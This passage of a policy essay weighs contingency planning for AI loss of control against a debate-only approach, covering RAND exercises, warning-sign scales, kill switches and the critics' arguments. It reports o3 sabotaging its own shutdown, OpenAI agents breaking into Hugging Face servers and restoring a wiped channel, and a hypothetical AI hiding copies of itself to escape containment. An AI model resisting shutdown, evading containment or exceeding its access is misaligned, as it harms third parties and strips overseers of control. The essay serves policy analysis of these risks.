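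By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They wanted to find the infected machines and switch them off, but said the United States hadn't worked out how to do this or built the tools. Players in every exercise wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed to end the crisis.

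Of RAND's 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Only one player in the third group came from government, while everyone in the fourth did. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people find missing than of how a real cabinet would behave. RAND also built the scenario around a loss of control, so the players' demand for plans against rogue AI is not evidence of how likely that threat is. The despair in the second turn can even support focusing on prevention instead of contingency planning, on the grounds that governments would lose such a crisis. But the players also named specific things they lacked, most of which a government can obtain in advance.

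### Naming the event

A contingency plan needs a definition of the emergency. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers have no shared understanding of what loss of control means in practice, although the term already appears in a Californian law, a Senate bill, a European code of practice and some companies' safety policies. The Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that gives a long answer when asked for a short one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". Officials would face an emergency every day under the broad definition, but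 if they used the narrow one they would not act until the disaster was well under way.

Warning signs are meant to fill the gap. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks, in which analysts first list the behaviour they would expect to see and then record each time they see it. Their list has seven items:

- scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate
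- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring access, money or computing power without permission
- competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to match the right one in training
- drifting away from safe behaviour after release

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models that it was about to shut down the computer environment they were working in. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but did not stop it in every model. In another case, a program learned the wrong goal from a simple video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the end.

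Other cases are weaker. An analysis of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code found security flaws in about 12%, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count as pursuit of a wrong goal. Human programmers write insecure code too, so these flaws are poor evidence that people are losing control of the AI that wrote the code. The web summary of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". If ordinary bugs count as warnings of lost control, officials will learn to ignore such warnings.

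The proposed scale for ranking the analysts' findings has five warning levels above a baseline. It is modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Label | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same sign |
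| 3 | High | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls and corrections fail, and people, the economy and national security suffer harm at scale |

The breach at Hugging Face, the first serious case, came five months after the scale appeared. It would have been hard to place on the scale, which combines where an incident happened with how bad it was. The agents started in a controlled test, as at Level 1, but did measurable harm to another company, as at Level 4.

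Its authors acknowledge that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in use everywhere, and that at the top of the scale people may have too little time to contain a problem after noticing it. They also leave it to later publications to say what anyone should do at each level, though a severity scale becomes part of a plan only when each level requires someone to act. This omission is common. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

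### Reporting an incident and ordering a shutdown

Incident reporting is the part of contingency planning that the law has developed furthest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet their obligations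 under the EU's AI Act.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. Somani and her colleagues also recommend protected channels through which employees can alert a government. These might help when some staff have noticed a problem but the people in charge have not.

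Someone then has to be able to stop the system. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring software now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping by default is the right rule because staff may be tired, uncertain or reluctant to interrupt expensive work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it is easier to design an alarm for an attack one has already studied. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but has concentrated more on testing whether the monitors can detect sabotage than on automatic shutdowns.

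How to respond is less clear once the agents have left the company's machines. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has authority to do what. A bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support in both parties and from some companies, but Curi (2026) notes in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that experts doubt whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. The RAND players wanted to shut down only particular machines, and they pointed out that this would require cooperation from the companies that make and run them, many of which are foreign.

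Gruetzemacher's framework is the most explicit about who should decide. It sorts responses into three classes by the harm they would do:

- Class 0 measures go no further than a single data centre.
- Class 1 measures cut off computing clusters, parts of the network or fleets of robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down power and production over a wide area and accept catastrophic damage in order to prevent something worse.

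Officials should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure itself would cause.

The framework also distinguishes accidents from adversaries. An accident might be a group of AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt share trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. They trip automatically, so nobody has to make a decision during the crisis, and operators can restore the system quickly afterwards. An AI that deliberately resists control requires an escalation ladder. Each step up needs approval from more senior officials, who keep the measure in force until they are confident that the threat is gone.

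Gruetzemacher concedes that officials will need to tell an accident from an adversary and that the framework doesn't explain how. The OpenAI agents' behavior suggests this could be difficult. They were chasing a test score, which sounds like an accident, but they soon replaced the message channel that OpenAI had wiped. A circuit breaker works only if cutting the connection ends the trouble, and these agents found another connection. It would be safer to treat any system that works around a cut-off as an adversary, whatever its goal.

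### Essential services and foreign governments

Shutting down a network or a power grid could itself kill many people. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions. An order to do this is hardly credible unless people can survive the shutdown, so whether a shutdown plan is usable depends partly on backup supplies. A president who knows that hospitals and food distribution would keep running for a month is much more likely to give the order in time. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their findings.

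The players in all four RAND exercises wanted backups for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted a list of the equipment to unplug first but had nothing better than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, so they used that. One group realised that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they were relying on to organise their response. This is an ideal finding for an exercise because the problem is obvious once somebody points it out, and a government can fix it beforehand.

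The plan must also cover the end of the emergency. Containment only confines the system, so the emergency resumes if officials restore the networks before removing it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits itself into pieces, hides them on household devices and reassembles itself once the news reports that restrictions are easing. No system has done this, and it would require long-term planning and great skill at hacking or persuasion.

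Agents on the internet can also cross borders freely, so no country could contain a widely distributed system without cooperating with other governments or violating their sovereignty. The players in every RAND exercise considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a private channel for it before any crisis. In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Its usefulness will depend on details such as who answers and how quickly. If American AI agents attacked Chinese power stations, Chinese officials would face the same puzzle as the players in the first turn. They would have to decide within hours whether to believe an American who told them that nobody had ordered the attack, and they would be more likely to believe someone they had already rehearsed with.

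### What China and the AI companies have prepared

China now plans for AI incidents through its general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that offer generative AI services. The guide defines ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, and follows the four phases that Chinese law prescribes for floods and epidemics, from prevention and monitoring through rescue to reconstruction.

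That gives officials a familiar procedure and established responsibilities, which the RAND players lacked. The contents are weaker as a defence against extinction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and security failures, not catastrophes. They recommend that China require developers to commit in advance to specific precautions for when a model reaches a defined dangerous ability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have proposed a voluntary version, with "yellow lines" that trigger more protection and "red lines" that can halt further development or release. Zhang and colleagues say they are interested in prevention, which they compare to fireproof building codes, rather than fire escapes, so the emergency response still has to be planned.

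In America, some of the planning takes place inside AI companies and concerns another kind of emergency. Curi reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told her that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The planners expected Democrats to gain power in the midterm elections and assumed they would move quickly to shut down AI. They also expected this to be difficult, because the economy now depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download capable models. OpenAI told her that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic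 declined to comment.

### When recovery is impossible

Many people who fear extinction think such planning is useless, because a superintelligence that can outthink everyone will foresee the plan and leave nobody to carry out the recovery phase. Gruetzemacher agrees that planning a response would be pointless in the cases he calls "impossible", where people can't regain control. But he blames the shortage of work on containment partly on the assumption, which he attributes to Yudkowsky and Soares, that every serious case is of this kind.

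He answers that engineers can move some cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly" in advance. Nobody has to outwit the machine if the defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted permission from equipment that humans control. Power stations could keep a shutdown switch that works only by hand and require two people on site to restart.

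These measures are sensible and would be just as useful against human saboteurs. But to be confident that no impossible case remains, engineers would need a complete list of the ways an AI could win, and Gruetzemacher doubts that any existing organisation could manage the work. He also concedes that an AI might get past the physical barriers by persuading the people who hold the keys. Planning therefore helps most against systems strong enough to escape their makers but too weak to defeat everyone else. That stage will be brief and lead to something much worse if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but if progress is slower, it may last many years, and planning could determine how those years turn out.

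People might also lose control without any emergency to respond to. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers behind the RAND exercises, worries in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people could hand over their decisions bit by bit, with no "clear, dramatic moment" when they lose the ability to shape their own future. Handing over those decisions might even feel convenient. A plan triggered only by an emergency would never take effect in this case. Regular reviews would be a better defence, such as a yearly test of whether a hospital or a tax office could still work for a week without its AI systems.

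Publishing shutdown plans also poses a difficulty, because a capable agent could read them. But outsiders can judge a company's plan only if the company publishes it, and Gruetzemacher hopes that credible plans would deter an AI from attempting a takeover. Governments could reasonably disclose who holds which powers and keep the technical details secret, as they do with plans against terrorism.

### Normalising the danger and serving the planners

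Some opponents of planning worry that once a government has a procedure for runaway AI, the danger will seem acceptable and the pressure to prevent it will weaken. Jackson's paper shows how easily this can happen. It assumes that "normal AI accidents" may be a lasting feature of life and treats resilience as a competitive advantage, because the country that absorbs accidents best keeps more of the profit from AI. That reasoning is sound for accidents that cost a billion dollars, since a country can recover from one. It doesn't extend to extinction, which would leave no benefits to weigh against the harm. Jackson applies the argument only to futures short of extinction, but a finance minister who borrows it may not be as careful about that limit.

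Contingency plans should include prevention, because otherwise they can make the danger easier to live with, as critics argue. For example, a plan could require developers to stop training more capable models at Level 3 on a severity scale. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer a weaker requirement, such as holding a meeting, but that would justify the critics' objection.

This raises the suspicion that planning serves whoever does it. The companies' "day after" work is the clearest case. According to Curi, it consists mainly of educating members of Congress, because executives know that regulation can't pass now but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The executives may well know more than anyone else about what would work, but they also have the most to lose from a shutdown. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is available, so a government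 without its own plan will probably end up with the industry's.

People who expect a catastrophe also have interests. Donors to the RAND centre that ran the exercises include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. The choice of scenario still matters, because players who spend two hours fighting a rogue AI will want tools for that purpose. It would help to rerun the exercises with an ordinary software failure as the cause of the attack, to see whether players order the same drastic measures.

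### Powers that outlast the emergency

A plan that lets officials cut off networks and seize data centres gives them powers they could misuse. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised worries about civil rights and security when they discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of connected products. A government could use a switch meant for rogue robots to shut down a newspaper's computers, and governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended.

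Emergency restrictions would be harder to end after an AI emergency than after a flood. Everyone can see when a flood has receded, but nobody can easily prove that no hidden copy of an AI remains on any device in the country. Under Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder, the restrictions would stay in force until somebody proved this. He observes that the only certain way to neutralise an adversarial AI is to keep some or all of the restrictions indefinitely, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone would choose to. A government that liked its new powers could do so by never declaring that the AI was gone.

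Planning in advance at least allows people to limit these powers while they are calm. A law could grant them for a short, fixed period and require the legislature to vote for each extension. A body other than the one holding the powers could decide when the danger has passed, and courts could review individual orders. The law could also tie each power to a level of severity, so that officials could not use an incident in one data centre to justify closing a national network. None of this would restrain a government determined to ignore the law. But a country without a plan may face the same emergency and grant the same powers overnight, without any limits.

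## The case for keeping to debate and research

Some people think extinction scenarios deserve study and argument, but no public alarm and no special programme. To them, the scenarios are stories, which are too weak a basis for measures such as shutdown powers and a second communications network. Some of them doubt that there is any danger. Others grant that there may be, but think that fear and planning would take attention from better uses or give more power to the companies that build AI. Part of their reasoning predates modern AI and comes from a dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

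### Nordmann's "if and then"

Promoters of nanotechnology in the early 2000s predicted machines that would read thoughts and treatments that would postpone death indefinitely, and philosophers began to debate who should have access to them. Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that the philosophers had skipped the question of whether any of this was likely. He found the same slide in one discussion after another:

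1. Someone describes a technology that may be possible, in a clause beginning with "if".
2. The rest of the sentence names a consequence that would matter a great deal if the technology existed.
3. The "if" drops out, and people discuss the consequence as though it were on its way.
4. Anyone who doesn't want to act on it now seems irresponsible.

His clearest example is ageing. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version of the argument, anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is already complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

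Extrapolation is one way a hypothetical comes to be treated as a prediction. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate. Nobody had given a reason to expect the rate to continue. Another way is reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann compared this reasoning to that of creationists who treat their doctrine as the equal of evolution because neither is proven.

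The comparison was harsh even then, since Bostrom asked people only to consider a possibility. Twenty years later, AI agents can break into another company's servers, and machine intelligence is no longer a good example of an incredible future. But Nordmann's description of the slide still applies to the later steps of an extinction scenario. The claim "If someone builds a superintelligence with the wrong goal, everyone may die" is worth discussing, but "The laboratories are about to kill us" leaves out the condition. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the "if" in the title of their book and argue for what follows it, so they don't commit the fallacy, though their case may have other faults.

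Nordmann's main complaint is that moral concern is scarce, so the time ethicists and officials spend on thought-reading machines is taken away from electrodes that already change patients' moods. He also argues that debates about enhanced humans are unintelligible, because people can't really imagine being something other than what they are. That objection doesn't apply to extinction, which is easy enough to understand.

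Nordmann preferred the order in which people had handled global warming. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or very plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of life under water. For new technologies, he recommended asking why anyone should accept a given promise about the future, and examining the visions used to justify research that is being funded now. Superintelligence is clearly such a vision in 2026. By Nordmann's standard it therefore deserves hard questions, though more about what AI companies are building and why than about the end of the world.

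### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered that ethicists should focus on where they can do the most good, rather than worry about whether they are speculating. She argued that a sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. She also warned that if ethicists waited for technologies to stop being speculative, scientists would have to work without ethical guidance.

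Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied in *Mind the gap revisited* that this kind of argument overlooks what else ethicists could be studying. Raising an irrelevant concern may do less harm than being caught unprepared, but while ethicists were debating mind-reading, hardly any of them were looking at how remote monitoring would change the relationship between patients and doctors. Nordmann and Rip asked for "reality checks" on predictions, and pointed out that nobody had much incentive to carry them out or to hold people to account for their claims.

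Roache and Nordmann both assume that attention is limited and should go where it matters most, but they disagree about how to choose among scenarios when nobody knows the odds. Roache's method needs some estimate of likelihood, which is missing for extinction. Nordmann's method avoids the estimate by staying close to what already exists, but it would miss a danger that arrives quickly. Roache's reply is stronger for AI than it was for nanotechnology, because being unprepared for extinction is much worse than being unprepared for a longer life.

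Other philosophers accept speculation but separate it from applied ethics. Armin Grunwald allows it in thinking about future technologies, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't call the result applied ethics. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Sven Ove Hansson argues that extreme examples can test a moral theory that claims to hold everywhere, but that in applied ethics they may do harm by diverting people from urgent problems. On this view, a ministry should have a better reason to discuss the paper clip machine than a seminar needs.

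### Too remote to work on

Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The following year Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed prominent AI researchers and reported that nearly all of them thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. On this view, if the danger was real but decades away, it could be left to later generations, who would understand the technology better and could deal with it more easily.

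The case for keeping to debate and research also assumes that people would notice the danger in time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this assumption as a series of steps, at any of which people could stop. Before a superintelligence could kill everyone, they would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, perhaps automate the whole economy, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one".

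But most of the checkpoints come after a superintelligence exists. It would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion, so Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could rely on cutting off its resources or shutting it down. That leaves the decision whether to build it, which people have to make before they have seen what it does. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

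The claim that the danger is remote has weakened more than any other argument for doing no more than debate. It rests on a forecast, and people who work on the technology have shortened theirs. Hubinger's estimate concerns the next ten years, though it is no more measurable than Ng's joke. Someone may still think he is wrong, but can no longer say that everyone who builds AI expects the problem to be generations away.

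### Present harms first

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of AI companies, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They accepted that progress in AI might make it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. But they thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories expected runaway AI only after a scientific advance nobody could predict. They argued that existing systems were already doing harm, and would worsen inequality and help governments and companies restrict people's freedom. Governments could start reducing those harms immediately, and the three saw little reason to trust governments that wouldn't do so with the harder problem later.

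They also challenged the signatories, arguing that industry leaders who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In 2023 it was reasonable to reply that hardly anyone believed this. The challenge is more awkward in 2026 for people like Amodei, who warns of grave danger but asks for a slower pace, not a halt.

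An editorial in the journal *Nature* went further in 2023 and told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its editors thought such talk drove countries to compete and let a small group of technology executives dominate discussion of regulation. A paper by Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for claims of this kind. It cites Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Concern about one danger may also increase concern about others, which researchers have since tested in experiments. One of the paper's authors has a side in this dispute, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, but Newsom's decisions are on the public record.

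The public's attention is probably less scarce than Nordmann supposed, since people can be angry about deepfakes and afraid of superintelligence in the same week. Attention is scarcer among lawmakers and engineers. A legislature may pass only one serious AI bill in a session, and an engineer who spends a month removing bias from training data has done little about extinction. The argument for focusing on present harms is therefore a reason to watch what work on extinction displaces in particular offices and budgets, but it doesn't show that extinction is not worth discussing.

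### A story that sells

Nordmann and Rip noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were also the first to call for ethical debate about it. Philosophers who worried about a predicted device lent credibility to the prediction. Critics of the AI companies make a similar charge about warnings of extinction, with much more money at stake.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), was dismayed that so few journalists examined where the September warnings came from, instead assuming that the people making the technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, which makes the danger look like further proof of their genius. He thinks the right answer to Hubinger's 10% is to reject the terms of the discussion rather than propose a different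 percentage.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication who has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. AI companies need investors to believe that they sell the most powerful technology in history, and saying that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful. Customers may also conclude that such a technology can handle everyday tasks like email. Serazio grants that the risks may be real.

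There is little evidence that fear of extinction brings in investment. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the boom after 2022, that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened researchers at the same time. Industries with dangerous products have usually played the danger down, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from reporting safety risks to the authorities. It would be odd for a company to suppress such reports if fear of its products attracted investors.

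Some insiders have also made sacrifices to give their warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Coxon gave up shares that were about to become his. People don't usually do that for someone else's marketing, which is a good reason to doubt that the warnings are a stunt. But it doesn't refute Serazio's point, because even an honest resignation may raise a company's value. It also doesn't answer Ball's question about expertise, because someone can know exactly how to train a language model and have no special knowledge of how a society would respond to a dangerous one.

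The sceptics' motives can be questioned too. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a rebuttal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the best-known sceptical essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay's appeal is little evidence of whether it is right, just as Anthropic's share price is little evidence about superintelligence.

### Ordinary resilience

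In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, with people remaining in control of important decisions. Narayanan had also written the 2023 reply to the statement on extinction, together with Lazar and Howard. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to take a shock and recover from it, and they argue that this doesn't require anyone to believe in the extinction scenarios.

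Supporters of this position argue that the most useful defences don't depend on what the attacker is. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse to help with fraud won't stop it. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff will stop much of it, whoever or whatever wrote the message. Similarly, a laboratory supplier that screens its orders makes an engineered disease less likely whether the customer is a terrorist, a terrorist with a chatbot or a misaligned AI.

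Kapoor and Narayanan also think that the usual political compromise would fail, because policies that reduce one risk can increase another. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many services dependent on the same model and its flaws. Releasing models openly has the opposite effects. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer policies such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which would do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

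But some of their recommendations don't meet this standard. They also favour open models and several competing regulators, and they concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. The extinction premise does matter here, since a government can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a follow-up written before the July breach, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the extraordinary interventions they want to avoid. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens those who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the ordinary legislative process. They cite the first draft of a 1995 Senate bill, which would have made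 it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. They also note that the American government restricted exports of encryption software, which later made online banking possible, because criminals might use it.

They admit that the coming years may be rough. AI could give attackers the advantage, as the early internet did when teenagers brought down major websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that Washington has done little about it, because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is the weakest part of their case. Hospitals have needed better security for years without getting it, and campaigners for public alarm can fairly ask where the money will come from if people aren't afraid.

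Resisting familiar attackers is also different from resisting a superintelligence. Lazar and colleagues argued that whatever a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help could do much sooner. That is a good reason to begin with people, but doing so is enough only if every route to extinction depends on some human failing that society would want to correct anyway. Swoboda and colleagues observe that one can always find a failing by looking back far enough, such as handing research over to AI agents too carelessly. But somebody has to study the extinction scenarios to know which kind of carelessness would be fatal.

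### How likely a disaster must be to deserve attention

The philosopher Huw Price replied to the *Nature* editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). His rule is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The burden of proof therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency room doctors follow this rule when they treat many patients with chest pain as possible heart cases, knowing that most are not. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

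Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold would stiffen the rubber seals. NASA officials were appalled at the prospect of another delay, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's management claimed to aim for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers thought the real risk was nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

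The aviation figure is of limited help because it is a rate per flight, and nobody has said what would count as a flight for superintelligence. Another objection is that a rule like this would forbid nearly anything, since a person can always invent a bigger disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the problem doesn't arise here because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but he is relying on personal estimates whose worth is disputed. Price also acknowledges that AI researchers are not in the same position as the *Challenger* engineers, who had designed the part that failed.

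Price's rule does refute the editors of *Nature* if they meant that people should drop the subject. To justify that, they would have needed to be nearly certain, and they had no comparable body of expertise behind them. But Price sets a low bar for taking a risk seriously, and funding research on it and debating it in public meets that bar. He asks only for one inclusive community of researchers who work on present and future risks together.

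More drastic measures need stronger justification, as they do in court, because mistakes do more harm. A mistaken research grant wastes some money, while a mistaken ban deprives people of a technology and a freedom. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their first Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Roache and Price could both reply that extinction would end every freedom. They would be right, but they would still need to show that the ban was likely to prevent extinction.

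### Who would also refuse debate

Hardly anyone on this side wants to stop people discussing extinction scenarios. The *Nature* editors came closest when they contrasted stories about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks", which suggests that a serious discussion would leave existential risk out. Ng's comparison with Mars also leaves little to discuss, but he meant it as a joke, not as a proposal to end the discussion.

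Nordmann's position is less clear. *Against nanoethics*, a first-hand account on the blog Soft Machines, reports that he began at a workshop by saying he wasn't really in favour of studying the ethics of human enhancement at all. In print, however, he welcomed improbable scenarios as a way for a society to reflect on itself, so long as nobody mistook them for foresight. He would probably accept a debate about what fear of superintelligence reveals about the people building it, but resist one about how to survive superintelligence.

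Lazar and colleagues say that extreme risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it. Etzioni joined the debate by publicly disputing the danger. Ball wants more debate, provided that it also covers the industry's right to set the terms, and Serazio's argument doesn't require anyone to stop discussing the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan go furthest in supporting debate, because they want governments to fund research by people who disagree with them.

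### What a debate-only policy would do

A government that followed this advice could still fund studies of the inferred steps in each scenario, including some that researchers from opposing camps design together. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that strikingly little is known about how criminals actually use AI, and the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it omits incidents that journalists don't cover. Officials could also say in advance what evidence they would find useful. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon is of little use unless it shows how much more help the model gives than an internet search.

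A standing panel might carry out the reality checks that Nordmann and Rip asked for. When a company claims that its next model will do the work of a researcher, or an employee claims that the model may kill everyone, the panel could publish the assumptions behind the claim and the evidence that would count against it. It should treat promises to investors in the same way as warnings to the public, since both are often about the same model.

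The government would not require licences, ban open models, run publicity campaigns or rehearse for an AI uprising. It would still need some regulation, because AI companies hold most of the evidence and outsiders can't study models or incidents that the companies keep private. Research therefore depends on rules that require disclosure and protect employees who speak up. Those rules overlap with the reporting deadlines that contingency planners want, which is one reason the two camps can often support the same bill.

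### The finding that would end it

People who ask for more research before acting should be able to say what result would make them act. Kapoor and Narayanan begin to answer this by calling a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course. Kapoor and Narayanan consider catastrophic misalignment speculative in the same way, but not nuclear war, because no amount of measurement will reveal whether one is coming.

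Waiting made sense with the asteroid because astronomers knew which measurement they needed and could make it years before the possible impact in 2032. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, but we can check the assumptions that make Kapoor and Narayanan calm against what happened in July 2026.

| What they assumed | What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| A system that pursues its instructions too literally will fail in low-stakes settings, and its makers will shut it down at once and redesign it | One OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' misuse of the package store in late May, but testing continued and the attack came in July |
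| Agents that single-mindedly chase a score will be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world | The agents gained nothing for their scores, but broke into dozens of another company's servers |
| Defences outside the AI system will limit the harm | Hugging Face's staff detected the attack and contained it |
| Developers will be able to detect deception, with AI's help | Investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards, but couldn't rule out that the AI they used to analyse it had misled them |

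The first assumption held up poorly, because it depends on organisations reacting promptly to bad behaviour and OpenAI didn't. The second was half right, but Hugging Face was still harmed. The third, on which the case for resilience mainly rests, held up, and the fourth remains open.

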